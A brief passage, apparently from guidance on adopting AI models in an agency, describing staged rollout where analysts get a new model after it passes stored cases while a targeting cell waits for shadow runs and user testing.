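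The 30-day goal is the same for every role, although a mistake does more harm in some roles than in others. An agency could give analysts a new model for searching and summarising as soon as the model passes the stored cases, while the targeting cell keeps the old one until the shadow run and the test with users are complete. If the old model's results are unacceptable, the cell should go back to working without it.
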